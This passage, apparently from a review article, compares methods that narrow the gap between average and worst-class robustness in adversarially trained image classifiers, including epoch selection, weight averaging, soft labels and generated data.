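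Several networks reach an average robustness of about 50% with a worst class above 30%, so that average does not require a worst class near 20%. That part of the gap comes from how the baselines are trained. But robustness in the other classes usually falls a little, and in the third row average standard accuracy falls by 3 points. Even the best worst-class figure is 16 points below the average, so the gap remains large.

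Some of the gains in worst-class accuracy that did not lower average accuracy may reflect a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues also applied their penalty for two extra epochs to two WideResNet-34-10 networks. In the first, which had been trained with plain TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 52.5% to 53.5% on average and from 23.2% to 36.3% on the worst class. The second had been trained with a stronger version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's parameters. Its robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 25.8% to 37.0%, but its average fell from 56.2% to 54.7%.

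### How the choice of epoch affects the comparison

Robust accuracy on the worst class changes a lot during training. Between epochs 101 and 120 of the PGD run in *CFA*, it often moved by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while the average moved by less than one. The epoch with the best average robust accuracy, 53.2%, had a worst-class accuracy of 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and the worst class was at 28.1%. Choosing the later epoch improves the worst class by almost 5 points without changing the training method.

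Averaging a network's parameters over many epochs smooths out these swings, and *CFA* also leaves out of the average any epochs in which the worst class does badly on held-out images. For PGD training, plain averaging gave 49.6% average and 21.3% worst-class robust accuracy. Leaving out those epochs gave 49.3% and 23.1%, and adding the separate radii raised these to 50.1% and 24.4%. More than half of the 3-point gain on the worst class therefore came from the choice of epochs.

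The same issue affects the method of Lee and colleagues, who averaged results over the last five epochs and found a gain of 9 points on the worst class. The soft-label paper repeated the comparison but chose, for every method, the epoch with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness. Worst-class robustness was then 25.9% for TRADES and 29.0% for the method of Lee and colleagues, a gain of only 3 points. Jin and colleagues report their best results under AutoAttack for the networks they trained from scratch, which may also make gains look larger than if they had used separate images to choose which results to report.

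### Richer labels, generated images and hard examples

Amerehi and Healy gave an ImageNet ResNet-50 extra outputs that identify how an image has been altered. During adversarial training, an attacked image's label gives 97% of its weight to the correct class and 3% to the output for the attack. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this lowered the average standard error from 32.2% to 26.7% and its standard deviation across classes from 17.8 to 16.8 points. The standard deviation fell proportionally less than the average, so this is not evidence that the method spreads errors more evenly across classes.

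The average robust error fell from 70.3% to 32.7%, but its standard deviation fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points. The lower error would mean a robust accuracy of 67% at a radius of 0.03, higher than the 62% that the best ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison reached at about half that radius. Amerehi and Healy tested only with PGD, and the extra outputs may have misdirected this attack. The result needs a test with AutoAttack before anyone can rely on it.

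Equal numbers of images per class do not prevent gaps between classes in distillation either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, trained small networks to match a robust network using only generated images. With equal numbers per class, the gaps were wider than in the robust network. When they generated more images of the vulnerable classes and also changed the images and attacks, worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 6.4 points higher than with the best earlier method.

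*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) limits the influence of hard images during training, rather than targeting hard classes. It divides CIFAR-10 into five easy classes (planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks) and five hard ones (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs), and the method raised robust accuracy in both groups. The gap between the groups did not necessarily close, and individual classes within a group may still have lost robustness.

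### The gap in standard accuracy

In the five-method comparison, standard accuracy on the worst class rises by only 1 to 3 points, much less than robust accuracy does in four of the five rows. It ends between 66% and 69%, whereas an ordinary ResNet-18 in the soft-label paper reached 86% on its worst class. In that paper, the standard deviation of standard accuracy across classes was about 3.3 points after ordinary training and 10.1 after robust distillation with the same softness for every class. Setting the softness separately for each class reduced it to 8.6, removing only about a quarter of the increase.

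Some methods even out standard accuracy further but reduce robustness. When Lee and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' reweighting method, the worst class's standard accuracy rose from 65.7% to 71.9% and the average rose by a percentage point, but average robust accuracy fell from 49.8% to 44.7%.

More data and a different attack norm are associated with a much smaller gap. Jin and colleagues started from WideResNet-28-10 networks that other researchers had trained with generated images, and added their penalty for two epochs:

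| Attack and generated images | Standard, average | Standard, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255, 1 million | 88.6 → 88.6 | 75.4 → 77.3 | 61.0 → 61.1 | 33.8 → 36.3 |
| ℓ2, 0.5, 50 million | 95.2 → 95.0 | 88.9 → 89.3 | 83.6 → 83.6 | 64.5 → 66.9 |

The penalty slightly raises accuracy on the worst class and barely lowers the average. The difference between the two networks before the penalty is much larger than the penalty's effect. Even without the penalty, the ℓ2 network's standard accuracy on its worst class was 88.9%, above the ordinary ResNet-18's 86%. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same 50 million images. The two rows also differ in both the attack and the amount of data, so the two effects can't be separated. But the ℓ2 network shows that adversarial training can leave a gap in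 standard accuracy no wider than the one ordinary training commonly produces.
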